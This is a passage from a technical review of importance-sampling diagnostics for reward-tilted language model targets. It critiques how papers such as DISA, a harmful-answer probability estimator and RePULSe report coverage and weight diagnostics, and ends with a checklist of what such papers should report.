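Plotting Ẑ as the draws accumulate takes no extra compute. Suppose the first C answer arrives at draw 50,000 and Ẑ jumps from 1.2 to 6.0. If no other C answer arrives, Ẑ declines to 3.6 by draw 100,000 as later draws dilute the large weight. This pattern is typical of a region the proposal rarely reaches, and it appears even if the user has not named the region.

A flat plot is weak evidence that nothing is missing, because more than a third of runs of 100,000 draws contain no C answer, and their plots stay at 1.2 throughout.

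### Comparing Ẑ across proposals

A different proposal may reach a region that the first one misses. The base model is a natural second choice because it can reach every text. Beh and colleagues show that if a proposal reaches a region much less often than the base model does, some numbers of draws are large enough to find the region with the base model but too small to find it with the proposal. Suppose the base model produces a text from the region once in 1,000 draws and a fine-tuned model does so once in 10 million. In 100,000 draws, the base model produces about 100 examples and the fine-tuned model almost certainly none.

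Comparing the two values of Ẑ can reveal the difference. Proposition 3 of Xu gives the expected value for a proposal that reaches only a set S of regions:

E_q[w] = Σ q(x)·p0(x)·exp(β·r(x))/q(x) = Z·σ(S), summing over texts x in S.

The proposal's probabilities cancel in the expected value of Ẑ, which leaves Z times the share of the target that the proposal covers. In the example, the expected Ẑ is 1.2 for the proposal that never writes C and 3.6 for the fine-tuned model that does, so comparing them shows that the first misses two thirds of the target.

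When two estimates of Z disagree, the higher one is usually closer to the true value. Weights are never negative, so by Markov's inequality Ẑ exceeds 20 times Z in at most 5% of runs, but no similar bound limits how often or how far it falls below Z. This applies to raw weights computed with the correct proposal probability, since an error in log q(x) can raise Ẑ for every text.

Agreement between two proposals is much less informative than disagreement. The base model and the proposal without C both give 1.2 in a typical run of 1,000 draws, because both miss the same region. The comparison is useful only if the proposals are likely to fail in different places, for example because they have different prompts, come from different training runs, or include a model prompted to try unusual strategies.

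Comparing Ẑ cannot detect wrong proportions, because the expected Ẑ is Z for any proposal that reaches every region. For example, a proposal that writes 98% A, 1% B and 1% C writes C 67 times too rarely, but its expected Ẑ is still 3.6, regardless of compute. ESS does detect this error, since the true ESS fraction is 2.2%.

Xu tested both halves of this result on the eight-component mixture. Three samplers each dropped components holding 10.38% of the target and placed a further 0% to 5.9% in the wrong proportions. The gap between their Ẑ and the true Z gave losses of 10.38%, 10.41% and 10.43%, so it measured only the dropped components. Users don't know the true Z, however, and when Xu replaced it with an estimate from a separate particle sampler that raised the tilt gradually, the measured losses were 5.8% to 6.4%. On the harder Many-Well target, where the lost regions held 0.8%, this kind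 of estimate showed no loss.

With too little compute, the reference tends to underestimate Z because it has to cover the whole target. If its estimate is as low as the Ẑ of the sampler under test, the comparison will not detect the parts of the target that the sampler misses.

### Mixtures of proposals

To combine the draws, a user should divide by the probability of each text under the whole mixture of proposals, not just under the proposal that generated it. Elvira and Martino report that mixture weights never give higher variance than separate weights when each proposal contributes a fixed number of draws and Z is known.

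Suppose we have 500 draws from the base model and 500 from the fine-tuned model that writes C. With separate weights, the base draws average 1.2 and the fine-tuned draws average 3.6 in a typical run, so Ẑ is 2.4. In about one run in 200, the base model writes a C answer, and that answer's weight of 240,000 pushes Ẑ above 240. With mixture weights, A, B and C answers get weights of 1.3, 3 and 12 whichever model wrote them, and Ẑ is 3.6 in a typical run.

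*Defensive importance sampling* includes the base model in every mixture to guard against lost support. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) shows that the variance can't be much higher than with the base model alone, but it may be far higher than with the best proposal in the mixture. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) adds that the method reverts to plain sampling as the base model's share approaches 1.

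*Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) extends the idea to proposals learned from data. One term in its variance bound shrinks as the safe component's share δ grows, because that component limits the damage from a badly learned proposal. The other term, δ/(1 − δ), grows with δ. The result covers continuous distributions, and someone sampling text would have to choose δ by trial and error.

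### The effective number of proposals

Mousavi and Elvira (2026), in *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, propose a diagnostic for mixtures, the *effective number of proposals* (ENP). It estimates how many of the proposals contribute something distinct:

ENP = 1 / Σ vₙ²·ρₙ.

Here vₙ is the share of the total weight that falls on proposal n's draws, and ρₙ measures how redundant that proposal is. For each of its draws, the user divides the weight of all similar draws by the weight of the similar draws from proposal n. The average of this ratio, capped at 1/vₙ, is ρₙ. It is 1 when no other proposal produces similar texts. ENP lies between 1 and the number of proposals, and adding copies of an existing proposal doesn't raise it.

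One test used a two-dimensional target with five peaks. With one proposal on each peak, the ESS fraction was 0.79 and ENP was 5.0. With all five proposals on the same peak, the ESS fraction was still 0.73, but ENP fell to 1.0. The results barely changed when the distance at which two draws count as similar varied from 1.5 to 4.

In a second test, 50 proposals started on one peak and adapted over 40 rounds. The standard method reached an average of 3.6 of the 5 peaks. Relocating 40% of the proposals whenever the ESS fraction fell below 0.5 raised the average to 4.75, with 22 relocations per run. Relocating them when ENP fell below 2.5 raised it to 4.9, with about one relocation per run. However, ENP can exceed the number of peaks reached, as it did for the standard method, which ended with an average ENP of 4.47.

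For text, region labels can replace distance, so that two texts are similar if they belong to the same region. ENP is then 1 for the base model paired with the proposal without C, both of which miss two thirds of the target. ENP is also 1 for two perfect samplers, because each makes the other redundant. Pairing the base model with the fine-tuned model that writes C gives about 1.16. A low ENP is a useful warning only when the user built each proposal for a different region, for example with prompts that each ask for a different strategy. ENP then shows whether the prompts all produced the same strategy.

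### Raising the tilt in steps

*Tempering* starts at β = 0, where sampling is easy, and raises β in steps, using the texts from each step to start the next. The table shows what exact sampling would give at each tilt in the three-region example. The third column is the number of exact draws needed for a 95% chance of including a C answer, and the last two give the average reward with and without region C.

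| β | C's share | Draws to find C | Average reward | Average reward if C is missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 300,000 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.02% | 14,000 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.45% | 660 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 8.8% | 33 | 1.29 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 67% | 3 | 8.35 | 0.27 |

The average reward is the slope of log Z with respect to β, so a sudden rise in the average means that a new region has begun to dominate. A run that never reaches C shows only a smooth, slow increase, as does a successful run on an easy target.

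Tempering reduces compute only if the sampler can use the texts from one step to write better ones at the next. The falling numbers in the third column don't show a reduction by themselves, because rejection sampling from the base model at β = 0.5 accepts about one draw in 455. Getting 660 exact samples therefore takes 300,000 draws, the same number as finding a C answer directly. In the example, B and C answers share an opening, so a sampler that keeps the opening of a B answer and rewrites the rest has a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing a C answer, ten times the base model's rate. Tempering doesn't make a region easier to find if there are no such intermediate texts.

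*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* used this approach on an 8-million-parameter model of children's stories to find texts that were very hard to read or had an extreme probability. The sampler cut a 100-token story at a random position, rewrote everything after the cut, and accepted or rejected the change so that the texts followed the tilted distribution. It ran at ten tilt strengths in each direction. The analysis dropped any tilt at which independent chains disagreed, then pooled the remaining samples with 200,000 direct draws from the base model, so the pooled samples came from a mixture that included the base model. With about 400 million tokens for each method, the tilted approach measured probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could.

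The paper also reports a check in which the chains ran for twice as many steps. Most estimates changed little, but some in the tails changed by almost 100%. It concludes that the tail estimates probably have the right order of magnitude. Neither this check nor the comparison between chains would reveal a region that every chain missed, because the partition functions at all the tilts are estimated from the same texts. In the three-region example, chains that never reach C would all give Z = 1.2.

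When Yang and colleagues applied the method to events whose probabilities they knew, it produced no hits on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They attribute this failure to small edits being unable to reach isolated groups of texts.

### Xu's search for missing regions

Xu's method searches for regions directly, without relying on the sampler to find them. It works on continuous targets and has four steps.

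1. Start an optimizer from many random points and let each run climb to a peak of the target. Refine the peaks using second derivatives and merge duplicates.
2. Estimate the probability around each peak from its height and curvature, as if it were a bell-shaped hill. Dividing by the total over all peaks gives an estimated target share p̂ⱼ for peak j.
3. Assign each of the sampler's draws to the nearest peak. The fraction assigned to peak j is q̂ⱼ.
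4. Add up p̂ⱼ − q̂ⱼ over the peaks where it is positive. This is the estimated share of the target that the sampler under-represents.

With the true shares, step 4 gives 67% for the base model in the three-region example and 27% for the fine-tuned model that writes C. The method therefore detects both missed regions and wrong proportions. It doesn't need Z, or even the probability of a draw under the sampler.

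The method also tests its own search. A result passes if using four times as many starting points increases the total estimated probability and the number of peaks by less than 10% each, and if less than 5% of the probability lies in peaks that only one start reached. Xu ran 60 configurations across three targets, four search sizes and five random seeds. Sixteen passed, and 15 of those had an error of at most one percentage point. Thirteen of the 16 used the largest search, of 1,024 starts. The thresholds are heuristic, and Xu did not calibrate them on separate targets.

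On the two hardest targets, a search that used 2.7% of the sampler's training compute estimated the missing share to within about 0.1 percentage points. The best particle-sampler reference used 282% of the training compute and was off by 0.8 and 11 percentage points. A tempering method that estimated the shares directly was as accurate as the search but used about 16 times as much compute.

The search can still miss a peak that few starting points lead to. If one start reaches a peak with probability α, then R starts all miss it with probability (1 − α)^R, and the self-test can't detect that they missed it. On a model of 13 interacting atoms, whose energy has about 1,500 local minima, searches with 6,000 starts found between 413 and 446 of them. At high temperatures, a search with 500 starts found only 3% to 4% as much probability as the larger searches. The heaviest peaks were not easy to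 find, although Xu had expected them to be.

Xu states that the method does not apply to discrete targets, which have no second derivatives. Some of its steps still have counterparts for text. Instead of searching for peaks, a user can prompt for unusual strategies or optimize for reward, then enlarge that search to see whether new regions appear. Counting the sampler's draws in each region is simpler for text than for continuous targets. The estimate of local probability has no direct replacement, because a region's most probable text gives almost no information about the region's total probability. A user has to estimate that total by sampling.

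### Weighing a named region

Suppose a search finds a text in a region that the run never visited. The text's weight relative to the base model can be computed directly from its reward. If the highest weight found in the region is 5, the 0.3% bound on the region's base-model probability from 1,000 draws limits its contribution to about 0.015, or 1.2% of the target. The region is then small enough to ignore, provided the search found its highest-weight texts. If the search finds a weight of 240,000, the bound is too loose to show that the region's share is small, and a further run is justified.

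That run needs a proposal that often samples from the region. When the weights within the region are equal, Yang and colleagues' variance formula gives a relative variance of (1 − r)/(r·n), where r is the proposal's probability of landing in the region and n is the number of draws. With a proposal that produces C answers 40% of the time, 100 draws estimate C's contribution to Z to within about 12%. The base model would need millions of draws for that accuracy. When the weights vary, the formula has another term for the mismatch within the region, and a finite sample can badly underestimate that term.

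There are several ways to build such a proposal. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) searches for inputs that lead to a rare output and reweights them. Angell and colleagues steer a model toward harmful answers, which requires examples of the behaviour. Yang and colleagues need no examples because they train a copy of the model on a smoother signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, and use the event itself only to count hits. A signal that covers only part of the event is dangerous because the copy may neglect the rest, whereas one that is too broad mainly wastes draws.

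They tested this on more than 300 events with known probabilities as low as one in a billion, using models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events below 1 in 10 million on the smaller model, 128 draws gave an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16. If C's estimated contribution were off by that factor in either direction, its estimated share of the target would be between 11% and 97%. Even 11% would be enough to show that a run with no C answers had missed something important.

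An estimate made this way is more likely to be too low than too high, because the proposal may miss some kinds of text in the region. A large estimated share is therefore good evidence that the original run failed, but a small one doesn't show that the region's true share is small.

### Why no search can certify coverage

For very short answers, a user can check everything. The base model's probabilities add up to 1, and *BEAVER* (2025) proves that the probabilities of a prefix's completions add up to the prefix's probability, provided that generation always ends. A user who can bound the reward of every completion of a prefix can therefore account for all of them at once. In the three-region example, the user would have to account for all but about 1.5 parts in a million of the base model's probability to show that the remaining answers hold at most 10% of the target. This may be feasible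 for answers of a few words, but not for arguments of several hundred tokens.

Without a bound on the reward, no number of scored texts is enough to rule out a large missing share. Xu's Proposition 4 covers any method that evaluates a continuous target and its derivatives at finitely many points, with finite precision. For every such method, there are two targets that look the same at all those points but have missing shares that differ by almost 100 percentage points. The proof adds a narrow peak that contains nearly all the probability, far from every point the method checked.

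The argument is even simpler for text, because changing the reward of one unscored text doesn't affect any scored text. To hold 90% of the target at β = 1, a single text with a base probability of e^(−200) would need a reward of about 202, which few reward models could produce. But a set of unscored texts with a total base probability of 1 in 100,000 would need rewards of only about 14.

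## Judging published estimates built on the weights

Readers of a published estimate usually can't repeat the run or search for missing regions, so they have to judge the estimate from what the paper reports. The table shows how large the errors can be by comparing the true values in the three-region example with those from a typical run of 1,000 base-model draws, which contains no C answer.

| Quantity | True value | Typical run |
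|---|---|---|
| log Z | 1.28 | 0.18 |
| Average reward under the target | 8.35 | 0.27 |
| Target share of region B | 8% | 25% |
| Reverse KL of the base model | 1.17 | 0.07 |

The run underestimates log Z by log 3, or about 1.1. In general, missing a share s of the target lowers log Ẑ by −log(1 − s), which is 0.1 for a tenth of the target, 0.7 for half and 2.3 for nine tenths. It also multiplies the estimated share of every other region by 1/(1 − s). In this run, the estimated reverse KL is too low by the same 1.1, so the base model appears to match the target almost perfectly.

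Estimated averages can be much further off than log Ẑ, because their error is s times the gap between the missed region's average and the average elsewhere. If a missed region holds a tenth of the target and its average reward is 12 points higher than elsewhere, the estimated average reward is 1.2 too low, while log Ẑ is only 0.1 too low. The estimated average can also be too high, as when a proposal that writes only C answers gives an average reward of 12.4.

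An estimate of how often a rare output occurs will be too low if the proposal never produces some kinds of that output. Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 draws, and the proposal never produces nine tenths of those answers. The estimate is then one in a million. At a million queries a day, that predicts one harmful answer a day, when the actual number is ten.

### DISA and the frozen partition function

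*DISA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains reasoning models towards a reward-tilted target so that they keep several ways of solving a problem. The loss needs log Z for every prompt. Earlier methods learn log Z during training, but DISA estimates it beforehand.

1. Draw eight solutions per problem from a much stronger model, Qwen3-235B, and compute log Ẑ from their weights. The base model is a Qwen model with 4 or 7 billion parameters.
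2. Fit a small neural network that predicts log Ẑ from the prompt.
3. Freeze the network and use its predictions throughout training.

For a text x and the model π in training, the loss is the average square of

log Ẑ + log π(x) − log p0(x) − β·r(x).

With the exact Z, this residual is zero for every text only if π equals the target. If the estimate of Z misses a region, a different model has the lowest loss. In the three-region example, if log Ẑ is too low by 1.1, the true target has a residual of −1.1 on every text and a loss of 1.2, while a model that writes A and B answers in the ratio 75 to 25 and never writes a C answer has a loss of zero.

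Wang and colleagues prove that if the error in log Ẑ is the same for every answer to a prompt, the target remains a stationary point of training on the model's own samples. They also construct a case in which another model has a lower loss than the target. The practical harm depends on the training code. If the code treats the sampled texts as fixed when it differentiates the loss, a shared error cancels out of the average update and only adds noise. But an exact log Z then doesn't push the model towards C either.

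An appendix states the usual condition for an unbiased Ẑ, that the proposal can produce every text that has nonzero probability under the target. Top-p sampling violates this condition, and Wang and colleagues sample the stronger model at temperature 0.6 with top-p set to 0.95. They then recompute the log-probabilities "with each model in inference mode", which leaves unclear whether the weights use the probabilities the sampler actually drew from. If the weights use the full model's probabilities at temperature 1, Ẑ is biased even over the texts the sampler can reach, and the error compounds over long solutions.

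Eight draws can also miss regions that the proposal does reach. They miss a region with 5% of the proposal's output about 66% of the time, and a region needs about 31% of the output to have a 95% chance of appearing. Missing a region does little harm if its weights are ordinary, because its target share is then small too. It can do serious harm if the region contains a kind of solution that the base model favours and the stronger model rarely writes.

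Wang and colleagues chose eight draws after a separate study of about 500 prompts. They drew 32 solutions per prompt from the same proposal, treated the estimate from all 32 as the truth, and measured how far estimates from smaller subsets differed from it. Going from 2 draws to 8 cut the variance of log Ẑ by about 75% and the median relative error by about 50%, and going to 16 gained little more. But averages of independent draws ordinarily improve by about these amounts when the sample grows fourfold, so the gains would level off at the same point whether the estimates were good or bad. The 32 draws also come from the proposal under test, so they have a 72% chance of missing a region that receives 1% of its output, and the study would not detect the resulting error.

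The paper reports no ESS or largest-weight share for individual prompts, and its pipeline does not discard prompts based on their weights. Its main diagnostic is the small network's error on held-out prompts, which was about 0.005 both with the default proposal and with a much weaker one, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. But average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 65.5% with the default proposal and 37.1% with the weaker one, compared with 29.7% for the untrained model. So the diagnostic did not distinguish a useful set of estimates from a much less useful one.

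Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to noisier estimates from the weaker proposal. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the held-out error of 0.005. A network that sees only the prompt can't predict random noise, so noise in log Ẑ should raise the held-out error by its own variance. Unless the estimates were rescaled before the fit, their random error can't have had a standard deviation above about 0.07. A proposal that misses correct solutions in a consistent way would fit the evidence better, because a network can learn consistent errors, but no experiment in the paper tests this.

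Reward normalization may add another error. DISA subtracts the average reward of a group of eight answers from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven of the eight offline solutions are correct, a correct one has a normalized reward of 0.38. If only one of eight is correct during training, its normalized reward is 2.65. At the paper's β of 15, this difference shifts the exponent by 34, far more than the 1.1 from missing region C. Wang and colleagues count this mismatch as approximation error and do not measure it separately.

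DISA's accuracy results are weak evidence about coverage, mainly because a model that solved every problem by one method would get full marks. With the 4-billion-parameter model, DISA averages 65.5%, against 64.8% for FlowRL, which learns log Z during training, and 49.4% for GRPO, a standard reward-maximizing method. However, DISA's score on the same model is 61.3% in a separate comparison with supervised fine-tuning. If both DISA figures come from the same setup, the variation between runs is several times the lead over FlowRL.

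The diversity results come closer. GPT-4o-mini rated the variety of strategies among eight solutions to each of 60 competition problems, on a scale from 1 to 5. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 3.90, DISA 3.72, FlowRL 3.40 and GRPO 3.02. DISA's lead over FlowRL is about two standard errors. However, the rating instructions assume 16 solutions and define the two lowest scores by at least 11 or 14 similar ones, which is impossible with eight. The judge also rates attempted strategies, whether or not they succeed. A high score therefore shows that a model still tries several approaches, but not that it uses them in the target's proportions or that the eight offline draws covered them.

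On easier problems, plain sampling from the base model would have given a stronger check. At β = 15, a correct answer has about 3.3 million times the weight of a wrong one, so the target is almost exactly the base model restricted to correct answers. If the base model solves a problem one time in ten, 1,000 plain draws estimate Z to within about 10%. The roughly 100 correct answers are also nearly exact target samples, and sorting them by strategy would show which strategies the target contains. Such problems are common, since the untrained 4-billion-parameter model averages 64% on the MATH-500 benchmark.

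### Estimating the probability of harmful answers

Importance weights can also be used to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed query. Angell and colleagues draw answers from the altered, less safe model described earlier and average p0(x)/q(x), counting harmless answers as zero. The estimate involves no reward tilt, but if the altered model rarely writes some kind of harmful answer, this affects the estimate in the same way that a missed region affects Ẑ.

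Angell and colleagues report that estimates from 500 to 1,000 such draws match those from 10,000 plain draws, a 10- to 20-fold reduction. That figure leaves out the extra work of scoring each answer under both models and of choosing the altered model. They used the same queries and models as in their test of repeated sampling, and the two estimates nearly agreed for most queries. On queries designed to bring out flattery or invented facts, the weighted estimates were at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size.

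The query-by-query comparison excludes every query for which 10,000 plain draws produced no harmful answer, which is 26% of the queries for Llama-3.1-8B, 73% for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. These are the queries where plain sampling works worst and a better method would help most.

The plain-sampling reference is also weak just above the cut-off. A single harmful answer in 10,000 draws is compatible with any true probability between about 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 1,800. Leaving out queries with no harmful answers also biases the comparison. A query with a true probability of 1 in 50,000 is included only 18% of the time, and its plain estimate is then at least five times too high. So at the low end, the comparison can't show that the weighted estimate is wrong and gives only weak evidence that it is right. It is informative mainly for probabilities of about 0.1% and above, where plain sampling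 yields ten or more harmful answers.

Some published estimates lie far below that range. For one query, the paper lists a probability of 5·10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and exactly 0 for Qwen2.5-7B, while rewordings of the same query get 0.0015 and 0.14. An estimate of 5·10⁻¹² means that every harmful answer the altered model wrote was almost impossible for the original model, but the original may still write other harmful answers. Even 10,000 plain draws from the original with no harmful answer would only limit the probability to about 0.03%, which is 60 million times the estimate.

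High estimates have better support than low ones. Angell and colleagues generated 25 rewordings of almost every query, picked the rewording with the highest estimate for each query, and drew 200 answers to it by plain sampling. The share of harmful answers agreed with the estimates. This confirms that the method finds real risks, but no similar test covers the queries it rates as safe.

Angell and colleagues choose their proposal by searching a family of altered models on a tenth of the queries, then use the best one for all queries. It had the lowest mean squared error against plain sampling among the alternatives tested. Queries with common harmful answers dominate that average, so a proposal can score best while missing most of the harmful answers to queries where such answers are rare. The paper gives no weight diagnostics for individual queries, which would help find these cases.

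Estimates that are too low make forecasts too low. Angell and colleagues use their estimates to predict the chance that at least one of n new queries has a harmful-answer probability above some threshold. If 1% of queries truly exceed the threshold but only 0.5% have estimates above it, the forecast for 100 queries is 39% instead of 63%. They test their forecasts by splitting the reworded queries into two sets and predicting one from the other. Both sets use the same estimator, so any kind of harmful answer it misses is missing from both the forecast and the outcome used to check it.

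*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful contrast in how it reports accuracy. It estimates how often randomly generated prompts lead to very long or repetitive answers. Its sampler uses no importance weights. Instead, it keeps the most extreme tenth of the prompts, explores around them and repeats. In each of four test cases, the average of five independent runs fell inside a 95% interval from plain sampling. The paper limits its accuracy claims to the range of probabilities that this comparison covers, and discloses that ties in the severity score can bias the estimates. The method can still lose a region whose prompts look ordinary at the early stages, and repeated runs would reveal that only if some of them kept the region.

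### RePULSe and a proposal that learns during training

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, use weights to decide which answers to train against. As ordinary reinforcement learning improves a model, the model samples low-reward answers less often, so training rarely corrects them directly. Their method, RePULSe, therefore trains a second model to propose low-reward answers, reweights that model's samples towards a target proportional to the current model's probability times exp(−β·r), and lowers the current model's probability of those answers.

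Here, missing a region leaves a kind of bad answer untouched rather than producing a wrong number. Zhao, Li and colleagues train the proposal to reduce the forward KL so that it covers as many kinds of bad answer as possible, but it learns from its own reweighted draws, which contain only the kinds it already generates.

The target also changes as training proceeds. Suppose one kind of bad answer makes up 90% of the target and another makes up 10%, and the proposal produces only the first kind. If training cuts the current model's probability of the first kind by a factor of 100, the second kind rises to 92% of the target. The weights can stay nearly equal and the ESS can stay high throughout.

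The paper's main text reports no ESS or other diagnostic of the weights, but its evaluation is stronger than that of many papers that do, because it measures the trained model directly. In a small experiment, DistilGPT2 completes "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and an output is bad if it contains a word from a fixed list. Zhao, Li and colleagues add up the probabilities of all bad outputs, which takes about 50,000 evaluations of the model. This total would include any kind of bad output that the proposal never found. Standard methods soon stop reducing it, while RePULSe reduces it much further.

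Exact sums are impossible for longer texts, so the larger experiments use plain samples from the trained models. The smaller model has 135 million parameters and writes up to 20 tokens, and the larger has about 1 billion and writes up to 100. An output counts as bad if its reward falls below a fixed threshold. The experiments repeat training 10 times for the smaller model and 5 times for the larger, and each trained model produces 50,000 or 10,000 samples, respectively, over held-out prompts. RePULSe gives a better trade-off between average reward and bad outputs, although it updates the model half as many times.

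The samples are drawn independently of the proposal, so the measured rate includes bad answers of any kind that the reward model recognizes. With only four or five samples per prompt, the rate is an average over prompts and can't show that any particular prompt is safe. Zhao, Li and colleagues report one total rate for all kinds of bad output, so the rate can fall while one kind remains. They acknowledge that the proposal has to keep exploring, and that this may be harder with larger models and with models that rarely produce bad answers. They leave methods for exploration to future work.

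### What a paper should report

These cases suggest a short list of what a reader needs in order to judge an estimate built on weights:

- The proposal exactly as it ran, including temperature, truncation and length limit, together with the probability in the denominator of the weights and any normalization of the reward. DISA's description leaves the denominator open, and its normalization can shift log Ẑ by far more than a missed region would.
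- The number of draws per prompt and the smallest region they would catch 95% of the time. For DISA's eight draws, that is a region with 31% of the proposal's output.
- ESS and the largest weight's share for each prompt, with the worst prompts listed, and the number of hits when the estimate concerns a rare event. The DISA and harmful-answer papers give none of these for individual prompts, and neither does the main text on RePULSe.
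- A comparison with draws from some other source, such as plain draws from the base model on prompts where these are adequate. DISA's reference of 32 draws came from the proposal under test.
- The range of probabilities that the comparison covers, the number of cases left out, and a mark on every estimate outside the range. A value of 5·10⁻¹² needs such a mark when the check stops at 1 in 10,000.
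- The spread over independent runs. DISA's two different averages for one model show why. A paper with only one run should at least give the interval that Dutta and colleagues recommend.
- The share of each named region in the draws and in the final model's output, whenever a paper claims diversity or coverage. A diversity score like DISA's, or a total rate of bad outputs like RePULSe's, can look good while one region is missing or one kind of failure survives.
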